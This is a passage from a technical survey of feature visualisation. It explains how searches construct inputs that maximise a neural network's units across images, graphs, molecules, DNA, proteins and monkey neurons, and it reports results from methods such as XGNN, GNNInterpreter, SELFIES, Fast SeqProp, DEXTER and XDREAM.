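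Their explanation is that the agent can recognise objects by small arrangements of pixels. These shortcuts work on the game's few visual patterns but behave unpredictably on other images, which a gradient search tends to produce. The credit model has the same weakness, because training on real applicants does not determine how it responds to an owner who also rents.

Hilton and colleagues propose a more general "diversity hypothesis", that a network tends to develop features people can interpret if, and only if, its training data are varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. CoinRun randomises the layout of objects, and the interpretable features they found mostly detected objects. To test the idea, they varied the number of training levels and trained two agents for each number. Two researchers then judged what share of each agent's features made sense. The table gives the averages.

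| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the ratings of interpretability are rough. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 52.5 per cent of the features interpretable and the other 8.75 per cent. The researchers could partly guess from the graphs how many levels an agent had trained on, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven". The failed attempt with random artwork counts against a simple version of it, unless variety matters only when the agent must handle that variety to do its task.

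Real observations worked much better. Hilton and colleagues ran a few thousand frames through the network, grouped its channels into directions and looked at the patches that activated each direction most. They found detectors for coins, saws and the ends of platforms. CoinRun displays two state variables, horizontal and vertical speed, as shaded squares in the top left corner of the frame. Because these squares never move, the researchers also looked for the strongest response at each position separately. The direction that detects coins also responded to the horizontal-speed square when the agent was running right at full speed.

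## Graphs, molecules and biological sequences

Graphs, molecules and biological sequences consist of separate parts, as text does, so a search can't adjust them by tiny amounts. But far fewer changes are possible. A ten-token text has about half a million neighbours that differ by one token, while the examples in this table have between 260 and 1,900.

| Input | Smallest change | Inputs one change away | What makes an input invalid |
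|---|---|---|---|
| Graph of 18 nodes, each of one of seven types | Add or remove a link, or change a node's type | 261 | Breaking a rule of its field, such as a limit on links per node |
| Molecule written as 20 symbols from a set of 14 | Replace a symbol | 260 | An atom with more bonds than it can form |
| DNA sequence of 101 letters | Replace a letter | 303 | Nothing, if it uses only A, C, G and T |
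| Protein sequence of 100 letters | Replace a letter | 1,900 | Nothing, if it uses only the 20 standard letters |

A search can often test every possible one-step change to a graph, molecule or biological sequence. It is harder to avoid invalid inputs and to find changes that help only in combination. Researchers have tackled these problems by changing the search method or the encoding.

### Building a graph one link at a time

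A graph is a set of nodes joined by links, such as atoms joined by bonds. A graph neural network keeps a list of numbers for each node and repeatedly updates it using the lists of neighbouring nodes. The network receives the links as a table with a 1 for each pair of linked nodes and a 0 for every other pair.

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *XGNN*, gave three reasons why the usual method for images fails on graphs. Backpropagation can't directly optimise the table of zeros and ones that records a graph's links, a graph with partial links means little to a viewer, and a gradient can't easily take account of rules such as how many bonds an atom can form. They therefore trained a second network, the generator, to build graphs that a classifier assigns to a chosen class.

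The generator starts from one node and adds one link per step, either between two existing nodes or to a new node. It learns by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network to favour actions that earn a high reward. The reward for each step is

(p − 1/c) + λ₁ × (average of p − 1/c over ten completed graphs) + λ₂ × r.

Here p is the classifier's probability for the target class, c is the number of classes, and r is negative if the step breaks a rule. With two classes, the first term is 0.4 for a graph with p = 0.9. For the second term, the generator finishes the graph ten times, and the algorithm averages the results. This can reward a link that is not useful yet, such as the first side of a triangle. If the total is negative, the algorithm undoes the step.

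Yuan and colleagues tested XGNN on a classifier trained on MUTAG, a collection of chemical compounds labelled by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. When the search started from a carbon atom, the graphs for the mutagenic class contained carbon rings and NO₂ groups, both of which chemists associate with mutations. Many graphs for the non-mutagenic class contained chlorine, but searches from other atoms also found graphs with chlorine that the classifier labelled mutagenic. Using only one starting atom could therefore have wrongly suggested that the classifier treats chlorine as a sign that a compound is not mutagenic.

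XGNN's only chemical rule limits the number of bonds per atom, so Yuan and colleagues warn that the graphs may not be real compounds.

### Relaxing the links of a graph

*GNNInterpreter* (Wang and Shen, 2022) uses gradients. It gives every possible link a probability and every node a probability for each type, then applies Gumbel-softmax to both. A link with a value of 0.3 passes on 30 per cent of the usual message between two nodes, so the network can process a partly linked graph.

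Relaxation can help when several changes work only together. Suppose a unit responds only to triangles, so for three possible links with values a, b and c it computes

f = a × b × c.

If all three links are absent, adding any one of them leaves f at 0, so testing single changes doesn't show which links to add. If all three start at ½, f is ⅛ and its slope with respect to each link is ¼. Gradient ascent then raises all three towards 1, where they form a real triangle.

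GNNInterpreter maximises the class score plus a term that keeps the graph close to real ones:

class score + μ × cos(representation of the graph, average representation of the class).

The representation is the list of numbers that the classifier computes for the whole graph, and the average comes from the training data. Further penalties limit the number of links and help keep the graph connected. Finally, the method samples whole graphs from the learned probabilities.

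The similarity term replaces XGNN's hand-written rules. When Wang and Shen removed it for the mutagenic class of MUTAG, the class score rose considerably, but the NO₂ groups disappeared from the graphs, which made the graphs worse at showing what the classifier uses on real compounds.

### How the two graph methods compare

Wang and Shen ran both methods on the same MUTAG classifier, using the settings Yuan and colleagues had published for XGNN. The table gives the average probability of the target class over 1,000 graphs.

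| | XGNN | GNNInterpreter | Random graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutagenic | 98.6% | 100% | 6.8% |
| Non-mutagenic | 99.1% | 100% | 93.2% |
| Time per class | 128 seconds | 12 seconds | – |

GNNInterpreter was about ten times faster, but the difference in probability was small. The non-mutagenic class is a poor test of either method, because random graphs do nearly as well. The classifier seems to assign this class whenever it detects no sign of a mutagen, so there may be no pattern to construct.

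For the mutagenic class, GNNInterpreter's example contained five NO₂ groups and XGNN's contained one. Wang and Shen consider GNNInterpreter's the better explanation. But one group may be enough for the classifier to label a molecule mutagenic. If so, the other four show only that repeating the group raises the score, as repeating a motif does in images.

The methods differed much more on Is_Acyclic, an artificial dataset of graphs with and without cycles. Yuan and colleagues had reported that XGNN produced cycles for the cyclic class and none for the other. In Wang and Shen's test, XGNN never generated a graph with more than two nodes. The classifier gave its graphs for the cyclic class an average probability of 7.6 per cent of belonging to that class, compared with 99.9 per cent for GNNInterpreter's. Wang and Shen had to train their own classifier because they could not load the original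 one. XGNN may therefore be sensitive to the classifier or its settings, but this comparison can't show which.

Better evidence for GNNInterpreter comes from predictions about new graphs. One classifier was trained to recognise a coloured five-node shape called House-X and had a test accuracy of 99.6 per cent. The graph that GNNInterpreter constructed for this class had the wrong shape, but the classifier gave it a 100 per cent probability of being House-X. Wang and Shen guessed from what the two shapes had in common that the classifier was checking only how many neighbours of certain colours each node had. They found eight other wrong shapes that would pass this check and attached each to 5,000 graphs. The classifier labelled between 55 and 88 per cent of these graphs as House-X.

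A similar guess about a four-node shape was less accurate. The classifier often misclassified six of the seven wrong shapes that met the condition but almost never misclassified the seventh, so the condition can't fully explain the errors.

*GIN-Graph* (2025) returns to training a generator to address GNNInterpreter's limitations, and adds rules and a score for choosing valid explanation graphs.

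### Why most edits to a molecule's string fail

A molecule is a graph of atoms, but chemists often store it as a string. The usual format is SMILES, which David Weininger introduced in 1988. Letters stand for atoms, brackets enclose branches, and matching digits mark the two atoms that close a ring.

An edit can break such a string in two ways. It can make the string unreadable. In CCCC1CCC1CC, the digits mark two carbon atoms whose bond closes a ring. Replacing the second digit with a C leaves the ring unclosed, so the string no longer describes a graph. An edit can also produce a readable string that breaks the rules of chemical bonding, such as CFC, in which fluorine has two bonds although it can form only one.

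Krenn, Häse and colleagues (2019), in *Self-Referencing Embedded Strings (SELFIES)*, introduced a format that prevents both errors. They randomly changed symbols in the string for one small molecule, MDMA, and checked how often the result was valid. DeepSMILES is an earlier attempt to repair SMILES.

| Symbols changed | SMILES | DeepSMILES | SELFIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9% | 35.1% | 100% |
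| 2 | 3.0% | 18.4% | 100% |
| 3 | 1.1% | 9.8% | 100% |

SELFIES achieves this by treating each symbol as a request. A decoder reads the string from left to right, keeps track of how many bonds the last atom can still form, and reduces any request that exceeds this number. Take the symbols F, =C, =C and #N, where = requests a double bond and # a triple bond:

1. F places a fluorine atom, which can form one bond.
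2. =C requests a double bond, but only one bond is available, so the decoder adds carbon with a single bond. The carbon can form three more.
3. =C requests a double bond and gets it. The new carbon can form two more.
4. #N requests a triple bond but gets a double one.

The result is FC=C=N, a valid molecule. A branch can't be left open, because the symbol after the branch marker gives its length. The decoder adds a ring only if the atom at the other end has a spare bond.

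Valid here means only that no atom has more bonds than it is allowed. The molecule may still be unstable or impossible to make. SELFIES also doesn't guarantee that a small change to the string will have a small effect on the molecule. If O replaces F in the example, the oxygen can form two bonds, so it forms the double bond specified for the next carbon. The molecule becomes O=C=C=N, and changing one symbol has altered both an atom and a bond.

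SMILES nevertheless remains the standard format, according to *How to Make Large Language Models Generate 100% Valid Molecules?* (2025).

### Gradient ascent on a molecule

Shen, Krenn and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Molecular Dreaming*, used SELFIES to apply the image method to molecules. Their system, PASITHEA, has a network with four layers of 500 neurons, trained to predict logP. A molecule with a high logP dissolves more readily in oil than in water. The training data were the 10,000 smallest molecules in QM9, a standard collection of small organic molecules.

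The search starts from a molecule's one-hot grid and follows the gradient to move the predicted logP closer to a target. Taking the symbol with the largest entry at each position gives the molecule. Every grid converts into a molecule because the search uses SELFIES, whereas many of the strings along the way would be invalid in SMILES.

The search worked poorly on pure one-hot grids, so Shen and colleagues replaced each 0 with a random number between 0 and an upper limit, usually set between 0.5 and 0.9. The search failed when the limit was much lower. The noise probably helps by making symbols easier to replace. An entry at 0.85 needs to gain only 0.15 on the chosen symbol to catch up with it, whereas an entry at 0 needs to gain 1.

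With a target of 3, the average logP rose from 0.36 to 1.52. With a target of −3, it fell to −0.29. Both averages were well short of their targets, but some molecules went beyond the range of the training data, with the highest logP reaching 4.29, compared with 3.22 in the original set.

When Shen and colleagues lowered the target logP for very simple molecules, the search added nitrogen, which suggests that the network had learned to associate nitrogen with a low logP. This makes chemical sense, because nitrogen groups often help a molecule dissolve in water. The search also tended to repeat a change that had worked, such as shortening a chain step by step.

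In one example that is harder to interpret, a molecule went from one nitrogen atom to two and then three, but according to the caption, the run was meant to increase logP. Either the caption is wrong or the network's response to nitrogen depends on the rest of the molecule.

SELFIES solves the validity problem, but the network still processes a blend of symbols during the search. *SELFIES and the future of molecular string representations* (2022) notes that the loss falls continuously while the molecule changes in steps. Between steps the molecule stays the same, so some of the improvement applies only to the blend. As with text, one should convert the result into a molecule and run the network on it again.

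### Constructing DNA sequences

DNA needs no special encoding, and relaxation is more likely to work with four letters than with tens of thousands of tokens. Each letter can start with a weight of about a quarter, so the search is less likely to discard the best one early, the way it discarded "hands" in BERT. If the search still picks a wrong letter, testing all 303 single-letter changes to a 101-letter sequence can reveal the mistake.

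Important patterns in DNA often suit relaxation too. A transcription factor is a protein that helps to switch genes on or off by attaching to DNA, usually at a short pattern called a motif. Suppose a unit scores one position of a motif as 2 for A, −1 for C, 0 for G and 1 for T. A blend of letters scores their weighted average, which is never higher than 2, so gradient ascent leads to pure A. A unit that adds such scores over several positions also has no false peak at a blend of letters.

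Biologists can also read the blend itself, because they commonly describe a motif by the frequency of each letter at each position. They draw it as a sequence logo, in which more frequent letters are taller.

Lanchantin, Singh and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Motif Dashboard*, trained a separate network for each of 108 datasets to predict whether a transcription factor would bind to a 101-letter sequence. For each network, they searched for the grid that maximises the binding score minus a penalty on the grid's squared length, as Simonyan and colleagues had done for images. They called this class optimisation. The formula in their paper adds the penalty, which is presumably a mistake because it would reward extreme values.

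Fifty-seven of the factors had a known motif in a public database to compare with the result. The AUC in the table is the chance that a network ranks a binding sequence above a non-binding one.

| Network | Average AUC | Results that matched the known motif |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 0.902 | 19 of 57 |
| Recurrent, which reads the sequence in order | 0.876 | 11 of 57 |
| Combination of the two | 0.925 | 13 of 57 |

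The database provides an objective check on the results, but the method recovered the known motif for at most a third of the factors. The most accurate network yielded fewer matches than the convolutional one. Lanchantin and colleagues suggest that it relies on relationships between motifs as well as the motifs themselves. The search may also work less well on that kind of network.

The starting point matters here too. *Predicting gene regulatory regions with a convolutional neural network* applied a similar search to another DNA classifier and found the choice of starting values critical. Some runs did not converge, and the published sequences may not be the best ones.

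### Fast SeqProp

Lanchantin and colleagues let the entries of the grid take any value. *Generating and designing DNA with deep generative models* (2017) instead passed them through a softmax. In *Fast activation maximization for molecular sequence design* (2021), Linder and Seelig identified two faults in this approach.

The first fault is that the search slows down as a letter's probability approaches 1. The slope of a softmax probability p with respect to its own entry is p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999. A letter that is almost certain is therefore very hard to replace, even if it is wrong. The second fault is that the networks were trained only on whole letters, and some give unreliable predictions for blends.

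Their method, Fast SeqProp, deals with the second fault by using a straight-through gradient like the one Jang and colleagues described, so the network receives a real sequence, drawn from the probabilities, at every step. To deal with the first, it rescales the entries for each letter across all positions:

new entry = γ × (entry − average) / standard deviation + β.

Suppose the entries for A at four positions are 10, 12, 8 and 10. Their average is 10 and their standard deviation is about 1.41, so with γ = 1 and β = 0 they become 0, 1.41, −1.41 and 0. Normalisation keeps their order but prevents them from all drifting to extreme values. The search also adjusts γ. A small γ keeps the probabilities even, so the sequences vary widely. As the favoured letters turn out to raise the score, γ grows and the changes become more local.

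Linder and Seelig tested Fast SeqProp on five networks that predict properties of DNA or RNA. For three of them, it did at least as well in 200 updates as earlier gradient methods did in 20,000. For the other two, it needed 20 to 50 times fewer updates.

The sequences contained patterns that biologists recognise. The sequence for a network that predicts binding of the factor SPI1 had several SPI1 motifs, and the one for a CTCF network had four CTCF sites. With the older softmax method, the search had not converged for most of the networks after 20,000 updates.

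Rescaling accounts for only part of the improvement. Linder and Seelig also tested a version that rescaled the entries but still fed blends to the network, and it performed worse than the full method. Relaxation may be easier with four letters than with a large vocabulary, but the networks still gave better results when they received real sequences.

### Protein hallucination and laboratory tests

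A protein is a chain of amino acids that usually folds into a particular shape. Anishchenko and colleagues (2021) designed new proteins using trRosetta, a network that predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence, and called the method hallucination. According to the Institute for Protein Design's *Deep learning dreams up new protein structures* (2021), they started with random sequences and mutated them until the network predicted a stable structure. They did not specify which structure it should be.

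The objective, as *Mega-scale experimental analysis of protein folding stability in biology and design* describes it, rewards predictions that differ from a background distribution. For each pair of amino acids, trRosetta assigns a probability to each possible range of distances. If p is the network's prediction and q is the background, the difference is

sum over all ranges of p × log(p / q).

Suppose there are four distance ranges and the background gives each a probability of 0.25. A prediction of 0.25 for each range scores 0, while a prediction of 0.97 for one and 0.01 for each of the others scores about 1.22. The search therefore favours sequences for which the network predicts definite distances, whatever those distances are.

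Anishchenko and colleagues had genes made for 129 of these sequences and produced the proteins in bacteria. Twenty-seven of the proteins (about 21 per cent) formed particles of uniform size and had spectra consistent with the predicted structures. Such spectra show roughly how much of a protein consists of coils and sheets, but not where each atom is. The researchers determined the full structure of only three proteins, all of which closely matched the predictions.

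Testing whether a designed protein folds has no real counterpart for text or images, because the result doesn't depend on human judgement, as it does when a person decides whether a picture looks like a dog. If the protein folds, this shows that the network's prediction holds outside its training data. Failure may mean that the search exploited an error in the network, but proteins can also fail for other reasons, such as clumping together in the bacteria.

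In *Hallucinating symmetric protein assemblies*, Wicky, Milles and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem with proteins made of several identical chains. A first set of 150 designs failed in the laboratory, and they suspected that the search had produced adversarial sequences. They kept the shapes but used another network, ProteinMPNN, to choose new sequences for them. Crystal structures of seven of the resulting designs closely matched the predictions. The shapes the first network predicted were therefore more reliable than the sequences the search had found.

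### Designing an object and explaining a unit

Most work on molecules and biological sequences aims to design something useful. The search can be the same as in feature visualisation, but a result that is good for one purpose may be bad for the other.

One of Linder and Seelig's networks, Optimus 5′, predicts how efficiently cells translate a piece of RNA into protein. Without a prior, the search produced sequences with a great many Ts, which the network scored highly. A later version of the network, trained on more data, correctly predicted that such sequences reduce efficiency. A designer would count the first sequences as failures, but they are useful for understanding the original network because they exposed an error in how it scored Ts that a prior might have hidden.

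Designers therefore often judge a sequence with networks that weren't used in the search. Linder and Seelig did this for enhancers, stretches of DNA that increase the activity of a gene. They compared designs made with and without a penalty that used a generative model to discourage atypical sequences. The penalty lowered the median score on the target network from 3.5 to 3.25, but raised it on an independent network from 0.43 to 0.55. A higher score on a second network suggests a better design, but doesn't show that the sequence explains the first network better, since the penalty may have removed features peculiar to the first network.

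Designers may also optimise a sequence for several networks at once. *Predictive design of tissue-specific mammalian enhancers that function in the mouse embryo* used gradients to raise the DNA's predicted accessibility and predicted activity together. The study kept sequences with predicted activity that was high in one tissue and low in two others, and chose 15 to test in mouse embryos. A sequence that meets all these conditions may be a good enhancer, but it is hard to tell which of its features affect which network's prediction.

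XGNN, GNNInterpreter, PASITHEA, class optimisation and Fast SeqProp were all tested on a network's predictions, such as a class or a chemical property. The same searches could target a neuron or an SAE latent inside the network, but a laboratory experiment can't measure a latent's activation. It could only test a claim about what the latent represents, for example that it responds to sequences that bind a certain protein.

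To explain a unit, it is more useful to find which parts of the constructed sequence its activation depends on, as Thompson and colleagues did for text. This is easy with DNA because researchers can test every single-letter change. If only eight neighbouring positions matter, those eight letters are a candidate motif, which researchers can test by inserting it into real sequences that do not activate the unit.

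## Searching through a generative model or without gradients

Most strings of DNA letters are valid inputs, but few random grids of pixels look like photographs and few random lists of words look like text. Researchers can avoid this problem by adjusting the numbers that a generative model turns into an input, as Mishra and colleagues did for the singing detector.

Researchers call this list of numbers, z, a latent code, which has nothing to do with the latents of a sparse autoencoder. With a generative model G, also called a generator, the search looks for

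z* = argmax f(G(z)),

and the constructed input is G(z*). If the generator has learned to produce realistic inputs, most candidates are plausible without any further penalty. The code can also change in tiny steps.

Suppose a generator draws rows of four pixels from two numbers, a and b, as (a, a, b, b). For the unit described earlier, which computes 3p₁ − p₂ + 3p₃ − p₄, a search over pixels produced stripes. The generator cannot draw those stripes. With its rows as input, the unit's activation becomes 2a + 2b, so gradient ascent raises a and b equally and produces a uniform row.

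The method needs a good generator for the type of input and a way to tell which of the generator's codes are better. If the network and the generator are both differentiable, backpropagation can pass through them to the code. Otherwise, the search has to rely on the results of trials, as in EPO-Assist, where a language model proposes new texts.

### Nguyen and colleagues' generator method

*Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2016) applied this idea to image classifiers. It used a generator now known as DeePSim, which Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox had trained to reconstruct a photograph from the 4,096 activations that the photograph produces in one of a classifier's last layers. Training also rewarded the generator for producing images whose activations matched the photograph's, and for producing images that a second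 network, trained to tell real images from generated ones, classified as real.

To visualise a unit, they maximised

f(G(z)) − λ × (length of z),

with λ = 0.005. They also kept every entry of z between 0 and three standard deviations, based on the codes of real photographs. This limit substantially improved the images, so the generator was not a sufficient prior on its own.

The images also depended on which layer the generator's codes came from. Codes from earlier layers produced repeated fragments, while codes from the last layers produced whole objects. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that each number in an early code affects only a small area, so the search changes details all over the image without controlling whether it contains one robin or four.

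The best images looked far more realistic than earlier ones, but the researchers had chosen their settings for image quality. They found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was. Image quality also declined when the network under study had a different architecture from the one used to train the generator.

The same method produced 160-frame videos for a network that recognises human activities. The frames did not follow smoothly from one another, which suggested that the network ignored their order. Nguyen and colleagues then shuffled the frames of a real video and found that this barely affected the network's classification.

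### Plug and Play networks and the prior on the code

Searches with this method tended to end at similar images, wherever they started. For the class "cardoon", a thistle-like plant, they produced close-ups of a plant against a green background. The photographs that most activated the unit looked much the same, but other photographs of cardoons were more varied.

Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, addressed this with a learned prior on the code. Each step of their search is

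z(new) = z + ε₁ × (R(z) − z) + ε₂ × gradient of log p(class | G(z)) + random noise of size ε₃.

R is a denoising autoencoder, a network that restores codes corrupted by noise. The difference R(z) − z points from the current code towards a more typical one. The gradient term raises the classifier's probability for the chosen class, and the noise helps the search move between different images.

Suppose the code is a single number, currently 4. R returns 3, and the gradient is 2. With ε₁ and ε₂ both at 0.1 and no noise, the prior contributes −0.1 and the class contributes 0.2, so the code rises to 4.1. If ε₁ is 0.5 instead, the prior contributes −0.5 and the code falls to 3.7. A prior that is too strong therefore pulls the image towards something generic.

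The formula includes older methods as special cases. Setting ε₁ and ε₃ to 0 gives ordinary gradient ascent. If R always returns 0, the prior shrinks the code at every step, as a penalty on its squared length does. With all three terms, the procedure approximately samples from a distribution instead of searching for its peak. Zhou and colleagues warned that the peak may be an atypical image.

Learning a good prior was difficult, and a separately trained autoencoder for codes helped little. Nguyen and colleagues had more success when R used the generator to turn a code into an image and a classifier to turn that image back into a code. The search then moved between different images much faster than the older method did, even with ε₁ at 0.00001 and almost no noise.

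For a neuron that an earlier study had identified as a face detector, the images included human faces, dogs' faces and objects that barely resembled faces, such as the windows of a house. The evidence that the images were more varied comes mainly from looking at them, and the researchers left out samples with a low class probability when they assessed variety.

The method is named for the option of replacing the classifier while keeping the generator. When a captioning network took the classifier's place, the search could construct an image to match a given description. The search failed for some subjects, including people and giraffes, which were not categories in the generator's training data. Nguyen and colleagues call the approach "modality-agnostic", but they tested it only on images.

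### DEXTER: searching for images through words

Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, in *DEXTER*, a paper from the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, used a search over words to construct images for a classifier. It reverses the usual situation, since a discrete space helps to search a continuous one. Each round has five steps:

1. Start with the words "A picture of a", followed by one or more blanks.
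2. Let BERT fill the blanks. Adjustable vectors placed before the sentence influence its choices, while BERT's weights stay fixed.
3. Use Gumbel-softmax to turn each choice into a one-hot vector, then convert it to the vocabulary of the image generator's text encoder.
4. Generate an image from the description with Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model.
5. Measure the unit's activation and use backpropagation through the whole chain to adjust the vectors.

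The gradient became too weak over such a long chain to guide the search reliably. Carnemolla and colleagues therefore recorded how well each word had worked in each blank, and trained the vectors to raise the probability BERT gave to the best word so far. The gradient of this extra objective passes only through BERT. The record also lets the search return to words that worked earlier, which might have helped Bäuerle and Wexler, whose search discarded the word "hands".

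The main comparison used 30 classes and 100 images per class. For 15 classes, annotators had found that the classifier relied on incidental features such as the background. For the other 15, it relied on the object itself. The table shows how many of the 100 images activated the target class on average. DiffExplainer is an earlier method that also uses a diffusion model.

| Description given to Stable Diffusion | Classes with incidental features | Classes with features of the object |
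|---|---|---|
| Class name alone | 43.1 | 86.4 |
| Description written by ChatGPT | 41.2 | 78.5 |
| Caption from DiffExplainer | 33.2 | 47.7 |
| DEXTER | 63.0 | 87.9 |

Over all 30 classes, DEXTER averaged 75.4, compared with 64.7 for the class name alone. The name is a useful baseline because it shows what Stable Diffusion would draw without any information from the classifier. DEXTER improved on it mainly where the classifier relied on something other than the object, since there was then something for a search to find. But the results varied widely between classes, and 15 is a small number, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

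Without the extra objective, the average fell from 75.4 to 11.8 for descriptions with several words, and from 43.9 to 23.7 for those with a single word.

In a user study, 100 people compared images from DEXTER and DiffExplainer with heatmaps showing which parts of photographs mattered to the classifier. They preferred DEXTER's images for their meaning and context, and DiffExplainer's for shape, texture and colour.

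The words can also help correct a classifier. In one collection of celebrity photographs, few of the blond people are men, so a classifier of hair colour tends to do badly on blond men. Carnemolla and colleagues used DEXTER's words to find such groups in the collection and trained a new classifier to do well on them. Its accuracy on its worst group was 91.3 per cent, compared with 90.4 per cent for the best competing method. On a collection of bird images, the method reached 90.5 per cent and the best competitor 92.4 per cent.

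DEXTER takes about ten minutes per class to optimise a description. It needs none of the classifier's training images, but it depends on what BERT and Stable Diffusion learned from their own data. It can only produce images that Stable Diffusion can draw from a few words. If a unit detects a texture that has no name, the image may show the most similar thing that has a name.

### XDREAM: evolving images for neurons in the brain

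An experimenter can measure how strongly a neuron in an animal's brain responds to an image, but can't calculate the gradient of that response. In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) therefore searched DeePSim's codes with a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the codes that worked best. They called the method XDREAM.

Each experiment began with 40 codes for grey textures. A monkey looked at a fixed point while the images appeared for a tenth of a second each, and electrodes recorded the neuron's firing. The algorithm kept the ten codes whose images made the neuron fire most and made 30 new ones by combining pairs of codes, usually ones with strong responses. One parent contributed 75 per cent of the new code and the other 25 per cent. Each number in the new code then had a one in four chance of a random change.

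The search ran for up to 250 generations, or 10,000 images, over one to three hours. Estimating a gradient by changing each of the code's 4,096 numbers in turn would take 4,097 images for a single step, but the genetic algorithm needs only a ranking of the codes it has tried. The generator also helps because changes to a code can alter shapes and colours, whereas random changes to pixels mostly add speckle.

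Ponce and colleagues ran 46 experiments on six monkeys' inferotemporal cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. They mixed natural images into every generation to check whether the neurons' responses were drifting. The response to constructed images changed significantly in 45 experiments, almost always upwards, while the response to natural images stayed stable or fell slightly.

They then compared each neuron's strongest response to a constructed image with its strongest response to a natural one. The difference was significant in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the constructed image produced the stronger response in 24 of these. The exception was a site that responded slightly more to photographs of an animal caretaker in a protective mask and gown. The constructed images for this site somewhat resembled that person.

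To check the method, the researchers also tested it on neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1), which respond to edges at particular angles. The angles in the constructed images matched the neurons' separately measured preferences fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.01 when the pairs were shuffled.

A monkey can look at only a limited number of photographs, so a better natural image may always exist. Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, avoided this limit by running the algorithm on artificial networks, without using their gradients. For a unit trained to recognise goldfish, the best of 10,000 random photographs produced an activation of 30.67, and the best of all 1.4 million in the collection produced 40.55. The search reached 72.42 after testing 10,000 constructed images, which is 1.79 times the activation from the best photograph in the collection.

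They repeated the test on seven networks, using 100 units from each of several layers. The constructed images typically activated the units more strongly than any photograph in the collection, except in the early layers of two networks. Starting the search from ten other random points changed the activation little, although the resulting images differed in detail.

The same approach could work for other models without a useful gradient, such as decision trees, or for models that people can access only by submitting inputs. It would still need a generator for the model's type of input and enough trials.

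### What the generator adds and leaves out

Suppose a unit responds only to the first pixel of a row, and the search uses the generator that draws (a, a, b, b). If the search starts with a and b at 0 and can't raise them above 1, it ends at (1, 1, 0, 0). The second pixel is bright only because the generator always makes it match the first.

Suppose another unit computes p₁ − p₂. Every row from this generator gives an activation of 0, so the search cannot find a row that activates the unit, although (1, 0, 0, 0) would.

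Real generators have similar effects. Some images in the monkey experiments contained a patch of the same shape at the centre right. Ponce and colleagues attributed it to the generator because it appeared in many contexts, including searches on artificial networks.

Natural-looking details are harder to attribute to either the unit or the generator. Nguyen and colleagues argue that if an image constructed for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit responds to grass. But a generator trained on photographs may add grass because grass and lawn mowers often appear together. The inference would be safer with a prior that contained no information about lawn mowers.

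Nguyen and colleagues tested how far the generator determined the result. They trained three classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They altered the photographs by rearranging their quarters for one classifier, swapping their colour channels for another, and blurring them for the third. With the same generator, the images for the altered classes showed the corresponding alterations, while those for the ordinary classes usually looked normal.

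DeePSim can therefore depart from realistic photographs when a unit responds to something else. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* explains that codes unlike those DeePSim was trained on can produce patterns that resemble no particular object. But the test does not show that every detail of an ordinary image comes from the unit. Scrambling or blurring affects a whole image, so its absence would be much easier to notice than a patch of grass that does not help activate the unit.

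### Repeating the search with a second generator

Using a second generator that produces a different set of images can help to separate the generator's contribution from the unit's. Suppose the second generator produces images of the form (a, b, b, a). For the unit that responds only to the first pixel, it produces (1, 0, 0, 1), while the first generator produced (1, 1, 0, 0). Only the first pixel is bright in both. The second generator also reaches an activation of 1 for the unit that computes p₁ − p₂, which the first generator could not activate.

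Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran this control on neurons in monkeys. For each neuron, they ran simultaneous searches with DeePSim, which tends to produce textures, and BigGAN, which produces realistic objects. They analysed 154 pairs of searches. The table shows how many searches significantly raised the neuron's firing. V1 processes images first, then V4, then the posterior inferotemporal cortex.

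| Brain area | DeePSim | BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

A researcher who had only BigGAN might have concluded that the V1 neurons did not respond to anything in particular. In the posterior inferotemporal cortex, the two generators worked about equally well but produced very different images. For one site, the DeePSim image showed a brown curved surface and the BigGAN image showed a birdlike creature on grass. The site responded about equally to both, and the creature's neck had a curve similar to that of the surface. Someone who saw only the BigGAN image could easily have concluded that the site detects birds.

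Wang and Ponce measured the resemblance by comparing the activations the images produced in an artificial network. The average similarity was 0.414 when both images came from the same neuron and 0.397 when they came from different ones. The difference was statistically significant but only about a fifth of a standard deviation, so the neuron had little influence on the image's overall appearance. The shared features were mostly local, like the curve of the bird's neck.

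Comparing images from different neurons also serves as a control with random units, because any feature that appears equally often for unrelated units probably comes from the generator. Wang and Ponce made the same comparison for units in artificial networks and again found that images for the same unit were more alike than images for different units.

Even a feature that appears with both generators may not come from the unit. DeePSim and BigGAN were both trained on ImageNet, so both may draw grass under a lawn mower. A generator trained on other data would be a stronger control. Xiao and Kreiman tried one trained on photographs of places and reached similar activations, but similar activations don't show that the images share the same features.

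## Testing whether a constructed input explains a unit

A high activation shows that the search worked. To explain the unit, one also has to say which other inputs activate it and which do not. "This unit detects dog fur" is a claim about every photograph the network might receive, and a single picture of fur can't establish it. A practitioner can test such a claim in four steps, starting with the easiest:

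1. Repeat the search from several starting points.
2. Compare the results with real inputs that activate the unit.
3. Use the explanation to predict the unit's activation on new inputs.
4. Check that the network processes the constructed input much as it processes real ones.

### Repeating the search and comparing it with real examples

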